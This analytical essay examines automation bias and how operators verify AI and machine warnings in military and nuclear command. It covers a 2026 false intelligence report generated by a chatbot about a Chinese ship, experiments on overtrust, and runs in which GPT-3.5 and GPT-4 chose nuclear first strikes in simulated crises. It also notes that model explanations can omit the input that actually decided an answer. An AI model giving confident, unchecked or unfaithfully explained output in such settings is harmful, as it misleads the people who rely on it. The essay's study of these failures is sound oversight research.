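The Aviationist's article lists the IFF malfunction among the causes of the incident, so its claim that no mechanical failure contributed is hard to accept. A navy official quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing faults in Aegis.

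Even so, the inquiry identified "multiple data points" that should have led the crew to recognise the jets as friendly. It concluded that the captain was wrong to shoot, given the information available to him. A voice call to the carrier, asking whether any aircraft were still on their way back, might have been enough to identify the jets.

Some of the crew on Gettysburg may already have known the jet was friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the incident in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the navy released its findings. By his account, one operator had earlier received a friendly IFF reply from the jet. Another recognised its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer does not name his sources, so these details are less certain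 than the rest, but they fit the official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes.

After the firing began, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," a warning that could be understood without interpreting sensor data. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

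### The Chinese ship, 2026

Analysts who write intelligence reports usually have more time than an air-defence crew. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed on 18 September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo.

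According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then called off the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, though boarding a Chinese ship by force could have caused a serious confrontation.

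All four sources are anonymous. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. It is also unclear how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post says an analyst at special operations command discovered that AI had generated the report, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that CNN's story does not explain the discovery.

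On the available evidence, the chatbot was at fault. But nobody has published the material the analyst gave it, and if that material was incomplete or out of date, the input may have been partly to blame. Keating regards the incident as a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking. Keating may well be right, but it is hard to be sure without knowing whether the analyst compared the chatbot's answer with anything else.

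The way to check the identification of the cargo was to trace it back to whatever document, image or intercept it came from. The analyst was best placed to do this. The officers who planned the boarding could also have asked for this check, but they were working from an intelligence report and may not have known that its central claim came from a chatbot. This closely matches Shanahan's warning about AI shaping information before it reaches the people who act on it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

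### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause. The strike was one of about 1,000 that day, in a campaign that relied on the Maven Smart System, command-and-control software made by Palantir.

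Maven's role in choosing this target is still unclear. Maven may have recommended the school based on the outdated information, and people may have approved that recommendation. Or planners may have put the site on a target list themselves and used Maven only to organise the strikes. Palantir has since changed the system so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This suggests that the company saw a weakness worth correcting, but it does not prove that Maven recommended the school.

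If the data was out of date, planners needed to check how old it was and look at the site again. A school does not move, so in principle they had days or weeks to do this, but the size of the campaign made it harder. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Planners could have reviewed many of them in advance, but anyone approving strikes on the day could not have reopened the file on each. Confirming that the coordinates matched the target list would not have revealed the error, because the list itself was the likely source.

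### What carries over to nuclear and space command

The air-defence crews had reasons to fire that missile-warning operators do not share. They believed they were about to be hit, and hesitation could have killed them. By Eyer's account, Gettysburg's orders that night were to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. An operator at Buckley cannot fire at anything, and a warning has to pass through several other people, and normally a second kind of sensor, before it reaches a president. That process would have been much more likely to catch a petty officer's mistake about altitude.

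Vincennes detected the airliner about seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. In Blair's timeline, however, a president has only about that long to deliberate over using nuclear weapons, and a wrong decision could kill millions of people instead of hundreds.

In most of these cases, there was also someone nearby with better information. Carlson was 18 miles away, the Truman's crew were expecting their own jets back, and the coordination centre in Tehran had cleared the flight. Missile-warning operators have no such person nearby, and nobody is stationed beside a satellite. The nearest equivalent is a colleague at another sensor. NORAD used to ask radar operators directly how confident they were. That practice would have suited Carlson, who had made an assessment but did not think anyone needed to hear it.

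If a warning satellite's record of where it is pointing were wrong, it would report a launch in the wrong place, much as the misaligned launcher gave the wrong direction for PS752. Stereo coverage would probably reveal the error, because the two satellites would give different positions for the launch.

The false report about the Chinese ship had nothing to do with missile warning, but it could have affected nuclear command more directly. If it had put American and Chinese forces on edge, officers would have thought an attack more likely and been readier to believe a malfunctioning sensor. They could have telephoned a radar site to check the missile track, but they would not have had time to trace their fear of an attack back to a chatbot.

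## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

Inquiries can explain why one crew accepted a false report, but not how often people make that mistake, because nobody investigates the times a crew quietly corrects a machine. In experiments, researchers can count both the mistakes and the corrections. Typically, participants make a judgement, receive advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and decide whether to take it.

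Automation bias covers errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong machine output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. In missile warning, passing on a false alarm would be a commission error, and overlooking a real launch because the system raised no alert would be an omission error. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice despite good reason to accept it. The students in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment who overruled a machine much better than themselves made this mistake.

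### A robot that guessed

People are easily swayed by a machine's advice when they cannot recheck the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that a mistake could kill children.

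The robot said that it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random and would contradict them half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
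| Changed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than coin tosses would have been. The robot's appearance made little difference. When its opinion appeared only in a text box, people still changed their answers in 65% of disagreements. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Its opinion had a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that it was equally likely whichever answer was correct.

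Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but many participants had reasonable grounds for trusting the robot. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, had nothing to check the robot's advice against, and never learned whether they had been right. Those in the online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. The experiment therefore shows more about how people behave when they cannot verify advice than about whether they neglect evidence they have. The result is still a serious concern for missile-warning crews, who also cannot take a second look.

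Participants sometimes kept their own answer when the machine disagreed. Those who did had been more confident at the start, and people were more reluctant to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

### When people can see for themselves

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report almost the opposite result from an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. They asked the trainees to guard a patrol with a remotely controlled gun, under orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels imitating those of an AI system that recognises objects,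 and some of the labels were wrong.

The labels made no detectable difference, whether they were correct or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it produced nothing like the mass reversals in the drone simulation. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is that the trainees could see what the stranger was holding.

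Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

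Participants switched from their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so if participants hardly ever switched after the adviser agreed with them, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. Many had little ability to judge the answer themselves, as participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, when guessing would have scored 50%.

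Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the middle group as knowing enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. That may be right, but switching was not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was correct.

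People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase is weak evidence about time pressure.

### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture.

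Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both percentages are based on all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that each group rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because they counted a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer after correct advice, so the 45% seems to include many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. They say they limited the analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they counted 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier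 rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and a disagreement in only about half of them.

The lower rate of commission errors among cadets is more convincing, though the reason for it is unclear. Cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, so the cadets' own judgement was a much better check on the advice. The difference in error rates remained after the statistical adjustment, which suggests that skill at the task was not the whole explanation. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may have helped. But background in AI did not predict errors in their adjusted results, and the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar.

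### Officers who preferred human advice

Military personnel can also be warier of a machine than of a person. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, stresses in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this is a single study with clear limitations.

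Those results seem to conflict with the reports of officers approving AI-selected targets in as little as twenty seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong about this, and attribute the strikes to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. The experiments and the reports could also both be accurate, since someone who knows that researchers are watching may take more care than an officer with hundreds of targets to get through.

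People who prefer human advice may still fail to check machine advice. Suppose officers approve 90% of strikes recommended by people and 80% of those recommended by AI. By this measure they are averse to the AI, but they may still be approving most of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to know which strikes were wrong and compare how often officers approved them.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers, who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They said they trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when people kept some control over it. The survey did not test whether these officers would catch a mistake.

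### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a situation closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. In each crisis, they estimated the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

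Two of the three groups also received an assessment they believed came from an AI system trained on military data. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but this assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
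| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

These percentages represent 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment had no group that received the same advice from a person, and people might have deferred to a human expert just as readily. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

Even so, this experiment is a better test of automation bias than the drone simulation, because people could check the AI's warning against the indicators in front of them, which did not support it. Nearly a third of those who had seen only correct assessments launched anyway.

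Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is a concern for nuclear warning, where serious machine errors are rare.

### Which remedies improve accuracy?

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. All participants in the drone and aircraft experiments did this, and many still switched to the machine's answer. Answering first is therefore not enough on its own, though these experiments cannot show whether it helped a little, because no participant saw the advice first.

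Tossell, Kuennen et al. (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, followed 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war. After they gave a first answer, their adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, and 48% changed their answer, with almost identical proportions for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy, but it shows that even a considered moral judgement can be quite easy to shift.

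Part of the explanation may be that people compromise between their own judgement and the machine's. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes them as roughly averaging the two. That works well enough when both are informative, but a machine with a broken sensor should get no weight.

Stronger measures may work better. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which design features that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest making people deliberate for a set time before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. The second option would hardly work for a missile alarm, but it could work for a recommendation about how to respond.

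Training people on machine errors has more direct support. In the nuclear simulation, seeing the AI fail obviously just once brought launches back down to the level of the group without AI. This was an improvement, but the experiment tested only one false alarm, and it included no case in which the AI correctly warns of an attack that the indicators barely reveal. People who had seen the AI fail may have become better at weighing its warnings, or they may have started ignoring them. The difference matters a great deal for nuclear warning, and a training programme would have to mix true and false alarms to measure it.

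General experience with AI may help people decide when to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice and then changed their answer on an algorithm's advice. Of the changes that affected accuracy, about half improved it among participants with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This is one of the few results that concern accuracy directly, but it is a correlation, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

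In the aircraft task, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested ones, while the matched public sample made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but it could not make them more accurate because both kinds of adviser were right only half the time. Such a label is useful only if the system has really been tested for the situation the operator is facing.

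Displaying a probability does not guarantee caution either. The AI in the nuclear simulation gave a 67% chance of a launch, which left a 33% chance that there would be none, and eleven people still chose to start a nuclear war based on that estimate. A fair test of whether showing a probability makes people more cautious would compare this result with responses to an AI that simply announced an attack.

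Some of these results suggest how a second human reviewer could go wrong, although none of the experiments added one and measured whether the pair made fewer mistakes. The robot in the drone simulation made people more confident by agreeing at random, and a colleague who agrees without checking the track might do the same. In the command-centre study, a person swayed the cadets as easily as a robot did, so a second officer who hears the first one's conclusion may adopt it. Two-person verification would be safer if each officer examined the track and recorded a judgement before either spoke.

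A second AI might share the first one's mistake. The thesis also put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models long since surpassed, through the nuclear crises ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither launched without AI advice, but with advice from the AI that had always been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Current models may behave differently, but a commander would need to test that before treating a second model's agreement as confirmation.

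Operators who expect to answer for a mistake may check a machine's advice more carefully. Dobos and colleagues describe another possibility, known as moral buffering, in which people follow a machine so that they can share the blame with it. Accountability might also increase agreement without improving accuracy, if reviewers are harder on officers who wrongly overrule a machine than on those who wrongly follow it. Neither the Dobos experiment with trainees nor the others described here varied how accountable participants were.

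### From volunteers to warning crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a survey of the public suited their task because they had no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Cadets in the follow-up were much better at the task and less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, which casts doubt on that argument. Results from online volunteers therefore probably overstate how often trained people would follow wrong advice. But the cadets were about 22 years old and had no experience with the system advising them. An operator who has used the same equipment for ten years may know its faults well or may no longer expect it to have any.

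Nobody knows whether real stakes would reduce or increase automation bias. People might try harder when lives depend on the answer, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than volunteers to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure can make it harder to think independently. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) points out that mental shortcuts are especially dangerous in a crisis, when information is incomplete and the consequences are grave. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

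Researchers also struggle to reproduce in the laboratory how rarely the machine is wrong. A warning crew may go years without a serious false alarm, whereas participants in the aircraft task received several pieces of bad advice in about 15 minutes. People who volunteer for a study of advice are also likely to suspect that some of it is false. The nuclear simulation came closer to real conditions because its surprise came at the end, but participants had only four earlier crises in which to build trust.

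Omission errors are even harder to study realistically. The drone and aircraft experiments could not measure them, because participants never had to notice something that the adviser had not flagged. A realistic test for missile warning would require operators to watch a screen for months without incident, then check whether they noticed one launch that the software had not detected.

A surprise also works only once for each person, which limits how much confidence any experiment can provide. Suppose 300 operators each faced one unexpected false alarm and all rejected it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1%. Few warning organisations could spare that many trained people for one test, and a 1% acceptance rate might be far too high for a nuclear alarm.

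The most realistic experiment would show an on-duty crew a false attack and let them believe it was real, as happened by accident in November 1979.

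## What operators can check in an AI assessment

Most of the advisers in those experiments gave an answer with little or no supporting information. The AI tools that the US military now wants to buy would also supply confidence scores, reasons and a record of their sources. That should give an operator more to check, if the extra information refers to something real and there is time to follow it up.

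### In service, in testing and on paper

Missile warning already relies on rule-based AI, meaning software that follows rules written by engineers. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and passes the result to operators for validation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In machine learning, the computer works out its own rules from examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data and is probably exploring machine learning.

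NORAD also uses Pathfinder, a system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the data previously stayed in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster.

FORGE is the newest software in service at Buckley. Space Operations Command, which ran the Space Force's warning units, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The command promised more speed and accuracy but did not mention AI. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the contractor describes AI and machine learning as part of the system. Neither account explains which judgements a learned model makes, and an operator would need to know that before deciding what to double-check.

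Less is known about the tools that would help commanders choose a response. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has said that it is developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3, but they acknowledge that they inferred much of this from open sources. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the national nuclear laboratories, but these laboratories research weapons and do not run warning centres. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he presumably did not count the older rule-based software.

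More recent evidence suggests slow progress. Scharre and Depp judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Space Systems Command has suggested an application that would identify the type of missile a missile-warning unit was tracking, but only as an example of what AI could do.

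### A filter for false tracks

The best-documented learned model in missile warning is a filter for false tracks, which are apparent missiles that turn out to be something else. According to Sodders's official account, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (2023), Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The filter uses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to classify each track as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the filter would enter service in 2025, but the Space Force does not seem to have announced that it did.

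The trial result is encouraging, but it's hard to know how encouraging without the number of real tracks. At the ratio Sodders gives, there would have been about 80. A filter that lost none of 80 real tracks could still have a true loss rate of nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level. The trial may well have included more real tracks, since the Buckley squadron reported about 1,000 missiles in 2020, far more than that ratio implies.

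Operators can check the filter's rejections only if they can see the rejected tracks. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching operators, which suggests that the filter hides these tracks. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the filter, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would show a doubtful track to the operator and leave the decision to a person. An operator can overrule the label on a visible track, but if the filter hides a real missile, the operator makes an omission error they had no chance to avoid. A sensible compromise would be to keep the rejected tracks in a separate list and have someone examine a sample of them every day.

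### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* also calls for the software to attribute events to particular actors and predict how threats will behave. Companies had until 24 September to reply, so the system is still only a proposal. Northrop Grumman and BAE have each teamed up with an AI firm to work on missile defence, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

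The requirements in the request are a good indication of what nuclear commanders may one day see on their screens. The request does not mention nuclear warning, but nuclear commanders depend on the same kinds of sensor data and intelligence.

The request requires the software to display new data within five seconds of arrival, and ideally within two, but sets no minimum time for a person to think. The flow of data is also expected to jump from 20 or 30 megabytes a minute to as much as five gigabytes, roughly 200 times the normal rate. Nobody could read the inputs at that speed, so an operator would have to concentrate on a few of them. The speed of the display gives the operator nothing to test, though it helps with verification if it leaves more time to telephone a radar site.

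DIU wants the results displayed to people and sent directly to other machines. It also wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or in an automated process. An operator could therefore be checking an assessment that another computer has already acted on. It would help if the operator could see which machines had received the assessment and could withdraw it, as theatre warning stations do with cancellation messages, but the published requirements include neither capability.

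American policy would restrict such links in nuclear command. Hays (2026), a different analyst from Hayes, quotes a policy statement in the 2025 defence act in *On the Precipice*, which says that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. This principle covers carrying out the decision but not the warning that informs it. Strategic Command has made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president as well. An automated link from DIU's software to a nuclear warning system would break that promise unless a person checked the result before it went further.

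Some of the requirements are hard to reconcile. DIU wants transparent reasoning, but it also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If a pattern is beyond human analysis, an operator cannot confirm it from the same data and needs other evidence. The request also calls for high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded, although an accurate confidence score would often be low in those conditions.

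### Why learned models are harder to check

An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out which inputs will trigger it. This let investigators of the 2003 Tornado shootdown conclude that the Patriot computer's criteria were too broad. A large learned model's criteria are spread across a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. Testers can see how the model responds to the cases they try, but they can't work out from these numbers how it will respond to the rest.

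The Institute for Security and Technology says nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. It connects this preference with deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. That consistency is useful for finding faults, but it isn't enough to verify a decision, because a learned model can also give the same answer every time, including a wrong one, without anyone knowing why.

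The shortage of examples is a bigger problem. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack. A model can learn from test launches, missiles fired in regional wars and a vast number of false tracks, but it can learn about a mass attack only from simulations. DIU says that being able to generate or use synthetic data would help a bid stand out. Simulated attacks contain their designers' assumptions about the enemy, so a model trained on them could miss an attack that did not fit those assumptions. It might also be very confident that a simulated attack was real if one entered the live system by mistake, as happened in November 1979, because the simulation would look just like its training data.

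Conditions also change after training. Stengel told C4ISRNET that engineers have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, and that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. A new satellite could therefore pick up kinds of glare missing from the model's training data. The reflection behind Petrov's false alarm in 1983 may have been the first of its kind since the system entered service, in which case a model trained on earlier data would have had no example to learn from. The software of the time failed too, and a learned model would not necessarily have done worse, but it would have been harder to predict where it would fail.

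Fusing sensor data into a single score can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose a satellite's data have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of a missile, but a radar that should have detected the missile finds nothing, which has a ratio of one in ten. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 100. Two independent sensors that each offer weak support, with a ratio of ten, also combine to 100. In the first case, one of the sensors may be broken and the operator needs to find out which, whereas in the second it makes more sense to wait for better data.

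A fused display should therefore still show each sensor's reading, as the boards did in June 1980, especially when a sensor that should be detecting something detects nothing.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated system gives 1,000 tracks a 90% chance of being missiles, about 900 of them turn out to be missiles. If only 600 do, the system is overconfident, and an operator who knows this can read 90% as 60%. Operators can discover this only from a record of past scores and what the objects turned out to be, not from a single alarm.

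A system can also lose its calibration when it moves from the laboratory into service. Suppose engineers test one on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and nine in ten of the tracks it scores at 90% are real. A real track is then nine times as likely as a false one to get that score (a likelihood ratio of nine). In service, false tracks are much more common, so a much smaller share of the tracks it scores at 90% are real.

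| False tracks for each real one | Chance that a track scored at 90% is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,200 | 0.7% |

Engineers can correct the scores if they know how common real missiles are among the tracks that crews receive, and they have years of records from which to estimate this. They cannot make the same correction for nuclear attacks, because nobody knows the base rate.

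No mass nuclear attack has ever happened, so testers have no record against which to calibrate a system's scores. To check a score of "95% chance of a nuclear attack", they would need to collect many cases in which the system gave that score and count how many were real attacks. Every known warning of a mass nuclear attack has been false. Testers could simulate attacks instead, but they would then be measuring calibration at an attack rate they had chosen themselves. The score might still be a reasonable estimate, as an expert's opinion can be, but it would not be a measured success rate.

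Operators would be better off with a separate score for each question. They can check a score for "this is a missile" against thousands of past tracks, and a predicted impact area against the places where test missiles landed, but they have no such record for checking a score for "this is an attack". If the software merges these into one threat score, the operator can't tell how much of it is based on past cases.

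### Sources and reasons

DIU requires data provenance, a record of where information came from and how it was processed. This is probably the most useful feature in the request for an operator. The record could show that a piece of intelligence was three years old, or that five apparently separate reports all came from one intercept and should count as one. It could also show that a claim came from a chatbot, which the officers planning to board the Chinese ship in 2026 may not have known.

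The record of where data came from can be accurate even when the data are wrong, as with readings from a broken satellite. A list of several hundred inputs would also be useless to a crew with three minutes, so the display should begin with the few whose removal would change the assessment. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. The disclosure would therefore have to appear on the assessment itself.

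The software's stated reasons are harder to use. An operator can check the track if the software reports that an object accelerated for three minutes and matched the brightness of a known missile, but may have nothing to check if it reports that recent activity is consistent with preparations for an attack.

A convincing explanation could make operators worse at catching errors. Suppose they accept 80% of correct assessments and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. Explanations lead them to accept more of the correct assessments, but their approval becomes weaker evidence that an assessment is correct, because its likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Researchers who measured only trust or agreement would count this as a success.

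There is little direct evidence about what would happen in a warning centre. The experiments with Israeli military personnel varied how much detail participants received, but the reported results cover their willingness to approve strikes, not whether they caught mistakes. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop commonly agreed that psychologists need to do more research on how people react to different ways of presenting information, with and without AI.

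An explanation may also be plausible without being the real reason for the answer. A language model generates both the answer and the explanation as text, and the explanation can omit a decisive input. Testers can check for this by changing the factor that the explanation names. For example, if the explanation for identifying a missile is its brightness, they can change the brightness in the input to that of reflected sunlight and run the model again. If the answer and the explanation both stay the same, the explanation is unreliable.

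Testers can also change an input that the explanation does not mention, for example by adding a report of a political crisis. If the score rises, the model is using the crisis as evidence even though the explanation omits it, and an operator who also allowed for the crisis would count it twice. Nobody could run these tests during an alarm, so testers would have to run them beforehand and tell operators how far to rely on the explanations.

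Shanahan judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have improved greatly since then, so they may no longer be too brittle. They are not necessarily less opaque, because a model can become much better at reaching the right answer without its reasons becoming any easier to verify.

### The case that AI improves verification

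AI may still help operators verify warnings more than it hinders them. Agahi points out that it could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a malfunction, and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Software trained on years of normal operation might detect computer or communications faults that crews rarely get to practise handling. Real data are also plentiful for this task, unlike for judging an enemy's intentions.

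Filtering out false events could also give crews more time to check each doubtful track. At 6,500 potential events a month, a new one appears every six or seven minutes. If the filter removes 80% of the false ones, the interval rises to about half an hour. Crews would still see about 240 false tracks for every real one, enough to keep them in practice.

AI could save less time during a nuclear warning. Blair allows about three minutes before the warning teams first state their confidence, so even instant analysis could save no more than that, and no software can make a warhead rise above a radar's horizon sooner. Those minutes would still be valuable to a president. But participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that rapid AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, leaving them with less time than before. The extra minutes would help only if commanders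 kept the old deadline.

Simpler changes that don't use machine learning might bring the same benefits. NORAD made its warnings easier to check in this way after the false alarms of 1980. The workshop's report recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it, and notes that the United States has no known guidance or metrics for doing so. A fault detector could also introduce a new danger. An enemy who jammed or damaged a sensor before an attack would cause unusual readings, and the software might attribute them to a broken sensor.

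The fairest test would give similar crews the same exercises with no new tool, with a simple rule-based alarm, or with the AI. Testers would freeze one sensor, point another in the wrong direction and feed in simulated data. They would also include scenarios in which the attack was real but some equipment had failed. They would count the false warnings each crew accepted and the true ones it rejected, and measure how long it took to decide. If the AI crews rejected more false warnings only because they had become more sceptical of everything, they would also reject more true ones. Giving explanations to only half of the AI crews would show whether the explanations helped.

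A separate test should measure how the software handles objects and conditions missing from its training data. Engineers could remove one country's missiles, or one kind of glare, from that data and then test the software on what they removed. The software should flag anything it does not recognise, because confidently identifying it as something else would be dangerous. DIU requires enough documentation for government evaluators to examine the models and their training data. But it treats validation against representative operational cases only as an advantage in a bid, and it should make this validation a condition of buying the software.

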